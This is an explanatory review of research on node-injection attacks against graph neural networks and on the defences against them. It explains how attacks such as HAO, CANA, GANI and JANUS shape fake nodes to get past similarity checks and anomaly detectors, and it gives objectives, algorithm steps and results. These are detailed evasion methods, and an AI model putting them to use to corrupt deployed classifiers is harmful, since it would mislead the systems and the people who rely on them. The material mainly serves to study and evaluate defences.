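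Theorem 1 is most useful as evidence that an attacker who can't edit the existing graph loses little by having to add nodes instead. It does not show that injection is stronger for the same attack budget, because it has no common measure of budget for the two kinds of attack.

### Why damaging features stand out

A standard way to compare two feature vectors is cosine similarity, which depends on their directions but not their lengths:

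$$\mathrm{sim}(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}.$$

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites.

In the earlier worked example, each change that makes the injected node more harmful also makes it less like the target. At (0, 1), the injected node has a similarity of 0 to the target at (1, 0). If the attacker follows the gradient to (−1, 2), the similarity falls to −0.45, and at (−2, 2) it is −0.71. The injected node's lead for class 2, written $g$ in the earlier inequality, is 1, 3 and 4 at these three positions.

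Chen and colleagues measure how well a node fits in with its neighbours by its node-centred homophily:

$$h_u=\mathrm{sim}(r_u,X_u),\qquad r_u=\sum_{j\in N(u)}\frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j\,d_u}}.$$

The vector $r_u$ combines the neighbours' features using weights like those of a GCN. The usual definition of homophily compares labels, but an attacker does not know all of them, so this definition compares features. If we use a plain average instead of these weights, as in the worked example, the target's homophily is 0.97 before the attacker injects the node at (−2, 2) and −0.16 afterwards.

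The researchers plotted the homophily of every node in a graph and found that TDGIA had created a large group of nodes with values far outside the original distribution. A modification attack had changed the distribution much less.

### Pruning dissimilar links

A homophily defender is a model that ignores or down-weights links between dissimilar nodes. In the simplest version, each layer skips any neighbour whose similarity is at or below a threshold $\tau$:

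$$H_u^{(k)}=\sigma\Big(W_k\cdot\rho\big(\{\,H_v^{(k-1)} : v\in N(u),\ \mathrm{sim}(X_u,X_v)>\tau\,\}\cup\{H_u^{(k-1)}\}\big)\Big),$$

where $\rho$ is the model's way of combining neighbours, such as an average. The node and its link remain in the graph, but no longer influence the target.

By Theorem 2, an injection attack on this defender does no more damage than the modification attack from which the mapping produced it. The theorem sets $\tau$ to the lowest similarity between any two linked nodes in the original graph, and it applies to modification attacks that only add links. It assumes that the injection attacker optimises features with projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient and moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest limit. It also assumes that a node's features reveal its class exactly, so with two classes every node's features are either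 (1, −1) or (−1, 1).

The last assumption makes the theorem much weaker than it sounds. With $C$ classes, two nodes have a similarity of 1 if they share a class and $-1/(C-1)$ if they don't. If the original graph contains even one link between classes, the defender removes every such link, including those that a modification attack adds. Both attacks then fail, so the theorem holds only because they tie. If the original graph has no links between classes, the threshold is 1 and the defender removes every link.

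By the proof's main lemma, similarity to the target never rises as PGD optimises the injected node. In the two-class case that the proof works through, this is also a tie: the similarity stays constant because the injected node starts exactly opposite to its target. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that injection is easier to stop than modification on real features, which take many values, and the evidence for that comes from the experiments.

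Chen and colleagues tested three homophily defenders:

- *GNNGuard*, introduced by Zhang and Zitnik in 2020, removes links between dissimilar nodes. Its released code compares every pair of nodes, so it is slow on large graphs.
- *EGuard* is a faster version that compares only linked nodes. At each layer it compares their current representations, and it gives more similar neighbours more weight.
- *RGAT* gives equal weight to every neighbour that passes the threshold, and adds layer normalisation between layers.

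On Cora, the three averaged between 64% and 67% accuracy across all the attacks, compared with 37% for a GCN. On the clean graph, they were about as accurate as the GCN. The two newer versions trained roughly 30 times faster than GNNGuard.

### What an attacker can do about the threshold

In the worked example, a defender with a threshold of 0 removes the influence of the node at (−2, 2). A node at (0.1, 2) has a similarity of 0.05 to the target and passes the threshold, but its lead for class 2 is 1.9. This is less than the original lead of 2.2, so the attacker needs two such nodes. If no feature can exceed 2, any single node that changes the label must have a first feature below −0.2, which makes its similarity negative.

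A higher threshold makes the attack harder still. At 0.1, the node at (0.1, 2) no longer passes the check, but two nodes at (0.3, 2) do, and they still change the label. Above about 0.41, the attacker needs at least three nodes. Above 0.71, the attack fails however many nodes the attacker injects, because every node that passes the check counts towards class 1. The target's genuine neighbours have similarities of 1 and 0.83, so a threshold of 0.75 would keep both and block every attack.

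Node-centred homophily averaged 0.90 in Citeseer and 0.59 in Cora, but only 0.31 in both Reddit and Computers, a graph of products that customers buy together. A strict threshold would probably remove many genuine links from the last two. For their main tests, the researchers chose thresholds between 0.1 and 0.2 that worked well both on clean data and under a PGD attack. The defenders' good results against plain PGD therefore partly reflect tuning for that attack.

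Chen and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a single injected node linked directly to its target, again assuming that features reveal the class. To change the target's label, the injected node must be sufficiently dissimilar from the target, and more so if the target has high homophily or features that clearly indicate its class. If every genuine link joins nodes that are more similar than this limit, a defender can choose a threshold that removes the injected link and keeps all the others.

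### A reward for resembling neighbours

Chen and colleagues also reject the degree distribution as a test of stealth, because someone could shuffle the features among all the nodes and produce a completely different graph with the same degrees. It is more useful to check whether the new links are plausible, since medical papers, for example, rarely cite papers on linguistics.

Their criterion is homophily unnoticeability. An attack meets it if

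$$m(\mathcal H_G,\mathcal H_{G'})\le\Delta_{\mathcal H},$$

where $\mathcal H$ is the distribution of node-centred homophily over a graph, $m$ is a distance between two distributions and $\Delta_{\mathcal H}$ is the largest shift allowed. In practice, the researchers do not set a value for $\Delta_{\mathcal H}$. They treat getting past homophily defenders as an approximate test of whether an attack meets the criterion.

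The attacker can't simply delete injected links that break the limit. Unrestricted optimisation makes the injected nodes so unusual that this would delete every link in the attack. The Harmonious Adversarial Objective (HAO) instead adds a reward for similarity while the attacker designs the nodes:

$$\min_{G'}\ \ \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}(G')\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{|V_I|}\sum_{w\in V_I}h_w .$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}$ is the usual attack loss, which is lower when the surrogate makes more serious errors, and $V_I$ is the set of injected nodes. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much similarity matters. The researchers tried values from 0.5 to 8 and kept those that did not weaken the attack on the surrogate. They still measured the final attack only by the errors it caused. Any injection attack that optimises features by gradient can use HAO.

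The reward compares each injected node with the weighted sum of its neighbours, while the defender examines links one at a time. So an injected paper with 20 links could resemble its neighbours as a group and still fail the check against some of them.

HAO also does not reward keeping the target similar to its neighbours. In the worked example, two injected nodes at (0.1, 2) get past a threshold of 0, but the target's homophily falls from 0.97 to 0.38. A defender who monitored each node's homophily over time might notice the change.

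Theorem 3 states that, under the assumptions of Theorem 2, adding HAO makes an attack at least as damaging to a homophily defender. The proof again shows only equal damage with and without HAO. In its two-class case, each optimisation step moves the injected node along a straight line between (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The node therefore points either directly away from its target, and the defender ignores it, or in the same direction, and it is harmless. No point on that line is the compromise HAO is supposed to find, a node similar enough to its target to survive but still harmful.

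### Choosing links to suit the features

Most earlier attacks chose links first and then features, assuming that the features would be as harmful as possible. HAO limits how harmful the features can be, so Chen and colleagues developed ways to take both links and features into account.

- *MetaGIA* estimates how each possible link would affect the loss after the features have adapted to it. It borrows this calculation from Meta-attack.
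- *AGIA* alternates between features and links. It temporarily treats each possible link as a number between 0 and 1, adjusts these numbers by gradient, and keeps the largest ones for each injected node.
- *ATDGIA* changes TDGIA's method of scoring targets.

ATDGIA reverses TDGIA's slight preference for confidently classified targets. Its score is $(1-p_v)\lambda_v$, where, as in TDGIA, $\lambda_v$ is the vulnerability score and $p_v$ is the surrogate's probability for the original class. The score becomes zero once the surrogate's prediction has changed. If each injected node has 100 links, a degree-2 target with $p_v=0.5$ scores 0.057, three times as much as a degree-1 target with $p_v=0.9$. TDGIA would always rank the degree-1 target higher.

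Considering every possible pair of target and injected node takes a lot of computation, so for the larger graphs the researchers ran MetaGIA and AGIA on small batches of the most vulnerable targets, one batch at a time.

AGIA uses the similarity reward only when it optimises features, even though it is meant to coordinate the choice of features and links. Applying the reward to links weakened the attack. The researchers suggest this is because a link is either present or absent.

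### Tests on 38 defence models

Chen and colleagues tested five attacks, with and without HAO, against 38 models on six graphs. The models are variations on six designs: the GCN, GraphSAGE, the graph attention network, RobustGCN, GNNGuard and RGAT. The variations add layer normalisation, adversarial training or both, so the tests covered fewer than 38 distinct ideas. All the attacks happened at prediction time and used a three-layer GCN as the surrogate. The defenders trained on clean graphs without seeing the test nodes.

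In the main experiments, the attacker tried to lower accuracy on the whole test set in each of four graphs. The table gives the highest accuracy that any basic homophily defender achieved. The PGD attack chooses links at random and optimises only the features. The "strongest HAO attack" column gives the lowest accuracy under any of the five attacks with HAO. The final column is for a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that uses only a node's own features.

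| Graph | No attack | PGD | PGD with HAO | Strongest HAO attack | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.74 | 83.08 | 52.60 | 42.18 | 61.75 |
| Citeseer | 74.85 | 74.70 | 69.05 | 60.91 | 65.55 |
| Computers | 93.17 | 84.91 | 79.33 | 74.77 | 84.14 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 70.77 | 68.18 | 55.38 | 45.59 | 52.49 |

The MLP is a useful baseline because no injection can affect it. If an attack pushes a GNN's accuracy below the MLP's, the owner would do better to ignore the links. Using links raises accuracy by 24 percentage points on clean Cora data but lowers it by nine under PGD with HAO. The strongest HAO attack pushed the best basic homophily defender below the MLP on all four graphs.

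The table understates how much accuracy some models lost, because the best defender can change from one attack to the next. On Cora, GNNGuard was the best defender under plain PGD, at 83.08%, but fell to 44.02% with HAO. RGAT was the best with HAO, at 52.60%, down from 79.28% under plain PGD. The two models differed even more on Citeseer, where adding HAO to PGD cut GNNGuard's accuracy from 74.70% to 33.83% but barely affected RGAT's.

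Averaged across all 38 models, HAO had a much smaller effect. On Cora it reduced accuracy under PGD from 61.09% to 56.63%, and under TDGIA from 66.86% to 65.22%. On ogbn-arxiv it made no difference to AGIA.

It is uncertain which adaptive method works best. ATDGIA did the most damage to the basic homophily defenders on Cora, but on ogbn-arxiv and Aminer, the paper's summary and its detailed results assign the same accuracy figures to different attacks.

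### Combined defences

Models that combined several defences held up much better. Under the most damaging attack on each graph, the best combined model scored 75.25% on Cora, 71.22% on Citeseer, 84.60% on Computers and 63.57% on ogbn-arxiv. All four scores are above the MLP's, though only by half a point on Computers.

These figures overstate how well the defence works, because they report whichever combination did best against each attack, while a real defender has to choose a model in advance. On Cora, EGuard with adversarial training and two kinds of layer normalisation had the highest average across all attacks, and its worst result was 69.49%.

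A GCN with the same additions but no similarity check had almost the same worst result, 69.25%. Pruning greatly improved accuracy against attackers who ignored similarity. Against plain PGD, for example, the EGuard combination scored 82.53% and the GCN combination 71.10%. But pruning barely improved the worst result on Cora, where adversarial training and normalisation provided most of the protection.

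In separate experiments, the attacker targeted 800 nodes in larger graphs. On Aminer, it injected 150 nodes, about 0.02% of the graph. The best basic homophily defender's accuracy on the targets was 53.16% under PGD and 34.62% with HAO. On Reddit, HAO lowered the corresponding accuracy from 92.44% to 56.44%.

The best combined defences also did worse in this setting and fell below the MLP on Computers, ogbn-arxiv and Aminer. The comparison is less reliable than before, at least for ogbn-arxiv. The MLP's accuracy there is exactly the same as in the earlier experiment, so the researchers may have measured it on the whole test set instead of the 800 targets.

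### What HAO costs the attacker

An injected node that has to resemble its neighbours can't use the most damaging features, so HAO weakens attacks on models that do not check similarity. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that attacks weakened further as they increased $\lambda$. On Cora, HAO also weakened attacks on some defended models. RobustGCN scored 71.34% under TDGIA and 73.38% when the attack used HAO.

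*Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* measured both sides of the tradeoff in 2025. The table shows its results for AGIA with injected nodes equal to 5% of the graph. The undefended figures are averages over the GCN, the graph attention network and APPNP, and the defended figures are averages over GNNGuard, EGuard and RGAT. The paper calls the numbers accuracies, but many are close to 1, so they are probably fractions of each model's accuracy before the attack.

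| Graph | Features | Undefended, AGIA | Undefended, with HAO | Defended, AGIA | Defended, with HAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0 or 1 | 0.920 | 0.923 | 0.981 | 0.910 |
| Citeseer | 0 or 1 | 0.938 | 0.950 | 0.992 | 0.942 |
| grb-cora | continuous | 0.860 | 0.877 | 0.987 | 0.828 |
| grb-citeseer | continuous | 0.862 | 0.865 | 0.992 | 0.856 |
| Pubmed | continuous | 0.924 | 0.951 | 0.994 | 0.930 |
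| ogbn-arxiv | continuous | 0.881 | 0.889 | 0.990 | 0.856 |

HAO weakened AGIA by less than three percentage points against undefended models and strengthened it by 5 to 16 points against homophily defenders. TDGIA lost more against undefended models, up to 5.5 points. An attacker who doesn't know whether the target model checks similarity would therefore usually do better with HAO.

HAO helped less on graphs with 0/1 features. For AGIA, the gain against defenders was 7 points on Cora and 16 on grb-cora, a version of the same graph with continuous features. According to the paper, this is probably because HAO relies on a surrogate model's gradients, which are poorly suited to features that can't change gradually.

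The paper also argues that an attacker can avoid most of the tradeoff. Its attack, QUGIA, starts each injected node as a copy of its target and changes only a few features, using queries to the model instead of a surrogate. On Cora with 5% injected nodes, it scored 0.815 against undefended models and 0.818 against the homophily defenders, lower than any of the attacks with HAO. The result depends on access to the model's answers, which Chen and colleagues did not allow their attacker.

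### Graphs where neighbours have different labels

Homophily defenders assume that genuine neighbours are similar, but in some graphs linked nodes usually belong to different classes. Chen and colleagues ran a smaller set of tests on two such graphs, Chameleon and Squirrel, whose nodes are Wikipedia articles. Only about a quarter of their links join articles of the same class, compared with 81% in Cora.

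HAO still worked against the homophily defenders. On Chameleon, the best defender kept its full accuracy of 61.89% under plain PGD, but its accuracy fell to 52.78% under PGD with HAO and to 36.93% under ATDGIA with HAO. The MLP scored 50.15%. On Squirrel, HAO improved the attacks by at most about four points.

The researchers were surprised that HAO helped at all, and suggest that GNNs may implicitly learn other kinds of similarity, such as whether two nodes have neighbours with similar labels. A simpler explanation, based on their own measurements, is that HAO and the defenders use only node features, and neighbours in Chameleon and Squirrel have fairly similar features despite their different labels. The average feature-based homophily was 0.62 on Chameleon and 0.58 on Squirrel, about the same as Cora's 0.59.

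The gains did not extend to all models. On Chameleon, HAO made the PGD attack weaker overall, raising average accuracy across every defence from 33.24% to 38.00%.

Pruning on such graphs can also produce misleading scores. In a 2026 benchmark, Ngo and colleagues found that GNNGuard removed every link in Chameleon. No attack could then change its predictions, so its misclassification rate was zero. Because this rate counts only changed predictions, any model that ignores links gets a perfect score, however inaccurate it is. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting accuracy alongside that of the MLP.

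### Later tests of similarity checks

On graphs where neighbours do share labels, Ngo and colleagues found GNNGuard the most effective of the defences they compared, but they tested only modification attacks. When the six optimised attacks made one edit per target at prediction time, an undefended GCN misclassified between 23% and 36% of targets on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. With GNNGuard, the average misclassification rate across the three graphs was 5%.

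In the plots by Chen and colleagues, modification still did real damage to homophily defenders, while injection without HAO did almost none. The newer results suggest that a similarity check can also stop most small modification attacks, so modification may have only a slight advantage over injection against these defenders. However, the two experiments used very different budgets and targets, and neither compared the attacks at an equal number of new links.

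GNNGuard's 5% may also be too optimistic. Ngo and colleagues left out attacks designed around a particular defence because they assumed neither side would know the other's method. GNNGuard had looked just as strong against injection until the attackers took similarity into account.

Other researchers now use homophily to check their own attacks. *Devil's Hand* (2025) describes a poisoning attack on systems in which users add random noise to their data before sharing it for graph learning. It compares the graph's homophily distributions before and after the attack, finds little difference, and concludes that the attack is highly resistant to defences based on homophily. This is weaker evidence than a test against a pruning model, because a small attack barely changes the distribution over a whole graph, even if its few links are dissimilar enough for a defender to remove.

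*JANUS* (2025) makes the opposite objection to HAO, that nodes which look normal individually may still form an unusual pattern together. A defender who examines only individual links would miss that pattern.

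## 2022 to 2026: hiding injected nodes, and guarantees that do not depend on finding them

An anomaly detector compares each node with the rest of the graph, whereas a homophily defender checks individual links. The graph's owner deletes the strangest nodes before running the GNN. Three attacks published between 2022 and 2025 (CANA, GANI and JANUS) are designed to evade such detectors by making injected nodes look ordinary. Other researchers have built defences, called certificates, that guarantee some predictions whatever the injected nodes look like.

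### How detectors find injected nodes

Most detectors in these tests are unsupervised, so they need no examples of fake nodes. Each one gives every node an anomaly score, and the defender removes the nodes with the highest scores. Tao, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Camouflage for Node Injection Attack on Graphs*, used five:

- *COPOD* measures how far a node's values lie in the tails of the overall distribution.
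- *PCA* finds the main directions in which nodes vary and flags nodes that vary in other directions.
- *HBOS* builds a histogram of each value and flags nodes that fall in sparsely filled bins.
- *Isolation forest* splits the nodes at random, over and over, and flags those that a few splits are enough to separate.
- An *autoencoder* compresses each node's data and reconstructs it, and flags nodes with large reconstruction errors.

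A GNN first summarised each node's ego network (the node and its surrounding nodes and links) as a list of numbers. The detectors took these numbers as input instead of the raw features.

On a sample of ogbn-products, the five detectors caught an average of 98% of the nodes that G-NIA injected. Without a detector, G-NIA made the GNN misclassify about 99% of its targets. After filtering, the rate was between 21% and 25%, slightly below the 25% on a clean graph put through the same filters. This is probably because filtering a clean graph removes some genuine nodes, which hurts accuracy, while filtering the attacked graph removes injected nodes instead. Adding HAO, the reward for resembling neighbours, lowered the detection rate only to 91%.

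### CANA: matching the surroundings of real nodes

Tao and colleagues define camouflage as a match between the distribution of injected nodes' ego networks and that of real nodes' ego networks. Their framework, CANA, can be added to any injection attack trained with gradients. Like Greedy-GAN, it trains a discriminator against the attack, but CANA's discriminator takes the whole ego network as input instead of one node's features.

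1. Train a surrogate model on the original graph.
2. Use the base attack, such as G-NIA, to inject nodes around a batch of targets.
3. Update the discriminator several times so that it gets better at telling real ego networks from injected ones.
4. Update the attack once, and return to step 2.

The attack minimises

$$L = L_{\text{atk}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{cam}} + \beta\,L_{\text{div}}.$$

$L_{\text{atk}}$ is the usual attack loss. $L_{\text{cam}}$ is low when the discriminator classifies injected ego networks as real, and $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when injected nodes differ from one another. Without $L_{\text{div}}$, the attack could produce near-copies of one convincing node, which would stand out as a cluster.

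To measure camouflage, the researchers use the Graph Fréchet Distance (GraphFD), adapted from a measure of how realistic generated images are:

$$\text{GraphFD} = \|\mu_r-\mu_m\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_m-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_m)^{1/2}\big).$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ are the mean and covariance of the real nodes' ego-network summaries, and $\mu_m$ and $\Sigma_m$ are those of the injected nodes. The first term compares the two averages and the second compares the two spreads. A lower GraphFD means better camouflage. On ogbn-products, CANA reduced G-NIA's GraphFD from about 26,750 to 100.

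The table gives the percentage of targets that the GNN misclassified. The first column of figures gives the range across the five detectors after filtering. The other two columns are for models with no filter but a built-in defence, either FLAG (a form of adversarial training) or GNNGuard.

| Graph and attack | Five detectors | FLAG | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ogbn-products, no attack | 24.87–25.54 | 21.11 | 19.29 |
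| G-NIA | 21.30–24.68 | 32.92 | 32.25 |
| G-NIA with CANA | 55.45–57.27 | 40.11 | 34.21 |
| TDGIA | 37.26–46.21 | 33.35 | 39.21 |
| TDGIA with CANA | 45.55–49.36 | 27.49 | 30.63 |
| Reddit sample, no attack | 9.15–9.25 | 8.05 | 17.59 |
| G-NIA | 8.15 | 22.99 | 17.99 |
| G-NIA with CANA | 45.18–50.57 | 36.38 | 24.04 |
| TDGIA | 10.94–20.24 | 20.09 | 26.34 |
| TDGIA with HAO | 8.15–9.45 | 15.79 | 50.47 |
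| TDGIA with CANA | 24.29–33.73 | 16.89 | 25.84 |

Filtering made G-NIA useless, but adding CANA let it fool the GNN on about half its targets. CANA helped far less on ogbn-arxiv, where G-NIA with CANA raised the error rate by at most five percentage points over the clean graph. A simple gradient attack (PGD) with CANA raised errors there from about 30% to 52–56%, but PGD with HAO did almost as well, at 52–53%.

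GraphFD measures only how well injected nodes blend in, so a low value does not mean a successful attack. On ogbn-arxiv, G-NIA with CANA had the lowest GraphFD of all the attacks but caused far fewer errors than PGD with CANA.

In these tests, the attacker injected as many nodes as there were targets, equal to 20% of the original graph, so one node in six was fake afterwards. On ogbn-arxiv this meant 33,869 injected nodes, compared with the 500 that Zou and colleagues had allowed on the same graph. Detectors usually assume that anomalies are rare, but this many injected nodes help determine what looks normal.

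Removing either extra loss weakened the attack. Average misclassification with G-NIA fell from 50.92% to 48.87% without the camouflage loss, and to 33.70% without the diversity loss. The researchers conclude that the camouflage loss matters more, but the printed figures show a larger drop without the diversity loss. They may have swapped the two figures by mistake.

Tao and colleagues say that uncamouflaged attacks do more damage than camouflaged ones when there is no detector, though they give no matching figure for CANA. They suggest that an attacker who doesn't know whether a detector is running should first inject 1% of the nodes without camouflage and switch to CANA if these fail. But an attack can fail for reasons other than a detector, and the trial nodes might alert the defender. CANA also increases training time, from 61 minutes to 201 for G-NIA on ogbn-products.

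### GANI: copying the graph's statistics

*GANI* is a poisoning attack that adds nodes one at a time to lower accuracy across the whole graph. It copies simple statistics from the original graph, whereas CANA learns what a normal node looks like.

GANI gives each injected node as many links as a randomly chosen real node has, up to twice the average, so the injected nodes vary in degree.

To set an injected node's features, GANI picks a class at random and finds the features that occur most often among nodes of that class. It gives the injected node as many of these as the average node has features, and sets each to its average non-zero value within the class, which is 1 for binary features. In a citation graph, the fake paper therefore contains the words that are most common in papers on its supposed topic.

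**Neighbours.** A genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidate solutions by recombining and altering them, chooses the links.

1. Exclude nodes that belong to the class the injected node imitates. Rank the others by the damage that a single link to each would do, and keep the top half.
2. Draw 40 random sets of neighbours from these candidates.
3. Swap some links between sets, and replace others at random.
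4. Score each set by how many test nodes the surrogate misclassifies. Many sets tie, because one new node changes few predictions, so the program prefers those that most reduce the share of same-class neighbours around the nodes they link to.
5. Keep the better sets and repeat, for 100 rounds.

With injected nodes equal to 5% of the graph, GANI lowered a GCN's accuracy from 83.6% to 77.3% on Cora and from 86.5% to 83.9% on Pubmed. The best competing attacks lowered it to 81.0% and 85.0%. Most of GANI's effect came from its links, since an attacker gains little from features that must look typical. On Cora, accuracy was 83.0% with GANI's features and random links, and 79.5% with random features and GANI's links.

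GANI also lowered the accuracy of Jaccard, a defence that removes links between nodes with dissimilar features before training, from 83.6% to 78.4% on Cora. It did so even though it deliberately links to nodes of other classes, which a similarity check might be expected to catch. One possible reason is that an injected paper made of common words shares at least a few of them with most other papers.

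The GANI experiments tested only one detector, DOMINANT, which uses a GCN to compress the graph, reconstructs both the links and the features, and flags the nodes with the largest errors. Its performance was measured by AUC, the probability that it gives a random injected node a higher anomaly score than a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. DOMINANT scored 0.32 on Cora, 0.43 on Citeseer, 0.49 on Cora-ML and 0.20 on Pubmed. When it flagged as many nodes as the attacker had injected, none of the flagged nodes were injected ones, so removing them would have left every injected node in the graph.

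A defender can exploit an AUC far below 0.5 by reversing the detector's ranking. On Pubmed, DOMINANT gave the real node a higher anomaly score than the injected node in about 80% of pairs, so treating the lowest-scoring nodes as the most suspicious would give an AUC of 0.80.

A simpler check, searching for nodes with identical features, would be even more effective. GANI gives every injected node of the same supposed class the same features. Pubmed has three classes, so the 986 nodes injected there would share only three feature lists, and the search should find them at once. The paper mentions that an attacker could add some randomness to the features, but its main results do not use any.

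### JANUS: local and global constraints

An attack could avoid duplicates and still leave a pattern across the graph. *JANUS* constrains both the features of each injected node and the structure that the injection creates.

The local constraint uses optimal transport, which measures the difference between two distributions by the cost of moving one onto the other. JANUS samples high-degree real nodes near the target, with features $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and gives an injected node with features $x$ the cost

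$$L_{\text{OT}} = \min_{\gamma}\ \sum_{j=1}^{n}\gamma_j\,\|x-x_j\|^2, \qquad \gamma_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_j\gamma_j=1.$$

As printed, the formula reduces to the squared distance to the closest real node, because putting all the weight on that node minimizes it. In practice, JANUS uses a smoothed version, which spreads the weight over several nodes and gives a usable gradient.

For the global constraint, JANUS trains a discriminator on subgraphs and gives the generator a short code with categorical and continuous parts. A second network must recover the code from the altered subgraph, so the generator is rewarded when different codes produce recognisably different structures. The discriminator pushes those structures to resemble real ones. JANUS also favours links to the target's existing neighbours, which form triangles of the kind common in real networks.

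The program learns to create nodes and links together through reinforcement learning. At each step it creates a node and a link, and receives a reward based on how much they increase the target model's error.

With one injected node and one link per target, JANUS caused a GCN to misclassify 60.7% of targets on Cora, 66.9% on Citeseer and 98.6% on ogbn-products, up from 19.1%, 25.1% and 23.2% on clean graphs. TDGIA reached 31.2%, 44.2% and 95.3%. JANUS may have done better partly because it learned from the target model's responses, while TDGIA used a surrogate model. On Citeseer, JANUS's success rate fell from 66.9% on the plain GCN to 56.7% with GNNGuard and 46.8% with FLAG.

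There is less evidence on detectors. Isolation forest had an AUC of 0.48 against JANUS on ogbn-products, compared with 0.90 against TDGIA with HAO. JANUS also scored best on two distances, from an injected node to the closest real node and to its own neighbours. Its local constraint minimises nearly the same quantity as the first, so a good score there was expected. The paper reports no attack success rate after filtering. The global constraint is meant to prevent unusual patterns across many injected nodes, but the only check for such patterns is a two-dimensional plot of the nodes.

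The JANUS paper claims that stealth makes the attack stronger, and removing both constraints did lower success on the plain GCN from 66.9% to 43.2%. But an undefended model does not penalise conspicuous nodes, and adding a constraint can't make the best possible attack stronger. More likely, the extra losses helped the reinforcement learning find better attacks than it found without them. Tao and colleagues found the expected tradeoff between camouflage and damage with CANA. As they raised the weight on camouflage, success against detectors rose at first and then fell, because the injected nodes became too similar to real ones to do much harm.

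### Does success against one detector carry over to another?

CANA's results are consistent across its five detectors. For G-NIA with CANA on ogbn-products, the misclassification rates after filtering differ by less than two percentage points. However, all five detectors use the same kind of ego-network summary, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent tests would be. A detector that used other information, such as account age or exact duplicates, might give a different result.

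Success against detectors does not reliably carry over to robust models. On ogbn-products, CANA made TDGIA more successful against every detector but less successful against FLAG and GNNGuard. HAO had the opposite effect on Reddit. TDGIA with HAO produced an error rate of 50.47% on GNNGuard, almost twice that of plain TDGIA, but no more than about 9% after any of the detectors was applied. GNNGuard checks whether linked nodes are similar, and HAO directly rewards that similarity. The detectors check whether a node is unusual for the graph, and HAO made TDGIA's nodes more unusual, raising their GraphFD on Reddit from about 23,900 to 59,600. A defender who used both kinds of check would be harder to beat than these separate tests suggest.

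Figures from different papers are hard to combine. Tao and colleagues report an error rate of 30.63% for TDGIA with CANA against GNNGuard on ogbn-products. In the JANUS experiments, the same attack and defence gave 84.1% on a sample of the same size, also with 2,099 injected nodes. The attacker had seven links per node in the JANUS experiments and three in the CANA ones, but other differences in the setup probably matter too.

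None of the three attacks was tested against a detector trained to recognise it. CANA's discriminator shows that such a detector is easy to build, but the attacker could train against that detector too.

### A guarantee from random deletion

A certificate guarantees that a prediction will stay the same under any attack within a stated budget, whether or not the injected nodes are detected. In *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023) published what they describe as the first certificate against node injection for general node classification. Its guarantee holds whatever features the injected nodes have, so camouflaging them makes no difference.

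The defence uses randomised smoothing, which replaces one prediction with a vote over many randomly altered inputs.

1. Make a random copy of the graph. Delete each link with probability $p_e$, and delete all the links of each node with probability $p_n$.
2. Use the GNN to classify the target in this copy. The target keeps its own features even if it has lost all its links.
3. Repeat many times and choose the class with the most votes.

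An injected node can affect a vote only if at least one of its links survives. Suppose the attacker injects one node with five links, and the defender sets $p_n = 0.9$ and $p_e = 0.8$. With probability 0.9, the random deletion cuts off the injected node. If it doesn't, each link disappears with probability 0.98, either because the deletion removes the link itself or because it removes the node at the other end. The chance that all five links disappear is $0.98^5$, or about 0.904. The injected node therefore cannot affect the vote with probability $0.9 + 0.1\times0.904 = 0.990$.

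For $\rho$ injected nodes with $\tau$ links each, the chance that every injected link disappears is

$$\tilde p = \Big(p_n + (1-p_n)\,(p_e+p_n-p_e p_n)^{\tau}\Big)^{\rho}.$$

In this share of the votes, the attack changes nothing. The certificate assumes the worst about the rest and gives them all to the rival class. If the predicted class had a share $p_A$ of the votes on the clean graph and the rival had $p_B$, then after the attack the predicted class has at least $\tilde p\,p_A$ and the rival has at most $\tilde p\,p_B + 1 - \tilde p$. The prediction is therefore safe when

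$$\tilde p\,(p_A - p_B + 1) > 1.$$

The table applies this to a target whose predicted class gets 80% of the clean votes and whose rival class gets 15%. Each injected node has five links.

| Injected nodes | Chance that all injected links disappear | Predicted class, at least | Rival, at most | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.150 | yes |
| 10 | 0.908 | 0.726 | 0.228 | yes |
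| 50 | 0.617 | 0.494 | 0.475 | yes |
| 60 | 0.560 | 0.448 | 0.524 | no |

The guarantee covers at most 51 injected nodes. Even if the clean vote were unanimous, the guarantee would cover at most 71, because $\tilde p$ must be above one half.

The method works because it deletes nodes. An older certificate against modification attacks deletes only links. If it deleted each link with probability $p_e = 0.8$, an injected node with five links would lose all of them with probability $0.8^5$, or about 0.33, so the certificate could not guarantee anything against even one such node.

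### What the guarantee covers and costs

In practice, the defender estimates the vote shares from a sample. Lai and colleagues used 100,000 random graphs for evasion attacks and set the statistical test for 99% confidence in the guarantee. If the vote is too close, the model abstains. They used only 1,000 graphs for poisoning attacks, because the defender has to train a new model on each one.

The table gives certified accuracy, the share of test nodes that the model classifies correctly and whose predictions it can guarantee. Each injected node has up to five links. Each figure is the best over several deletion rates, so a single model might not achieve all the figures in a row.

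| Graph and attack | No attack | 3 injected nodes | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, evasion | 0.735 | 0.730 | 0.730 | 0.729 |
| Citeseer, evasion | 0.674 | 0.666 | 0.666 | 0.666 |
| Cora-ML, poisoning | 0.819 | 0.666 | 0.587 | 0.554 |
| Citeseer, poisoning | 0.717 | 0.530 | 0.462 | 0.428 |

Deleting only links gave a certified accuracy of zero under all of these attacks. The new guarantee against evasion lowers clean accuracy by about eight points on Cora-ML, where an ordinary GCN scores 0.816, and by about three points on Citeseer.

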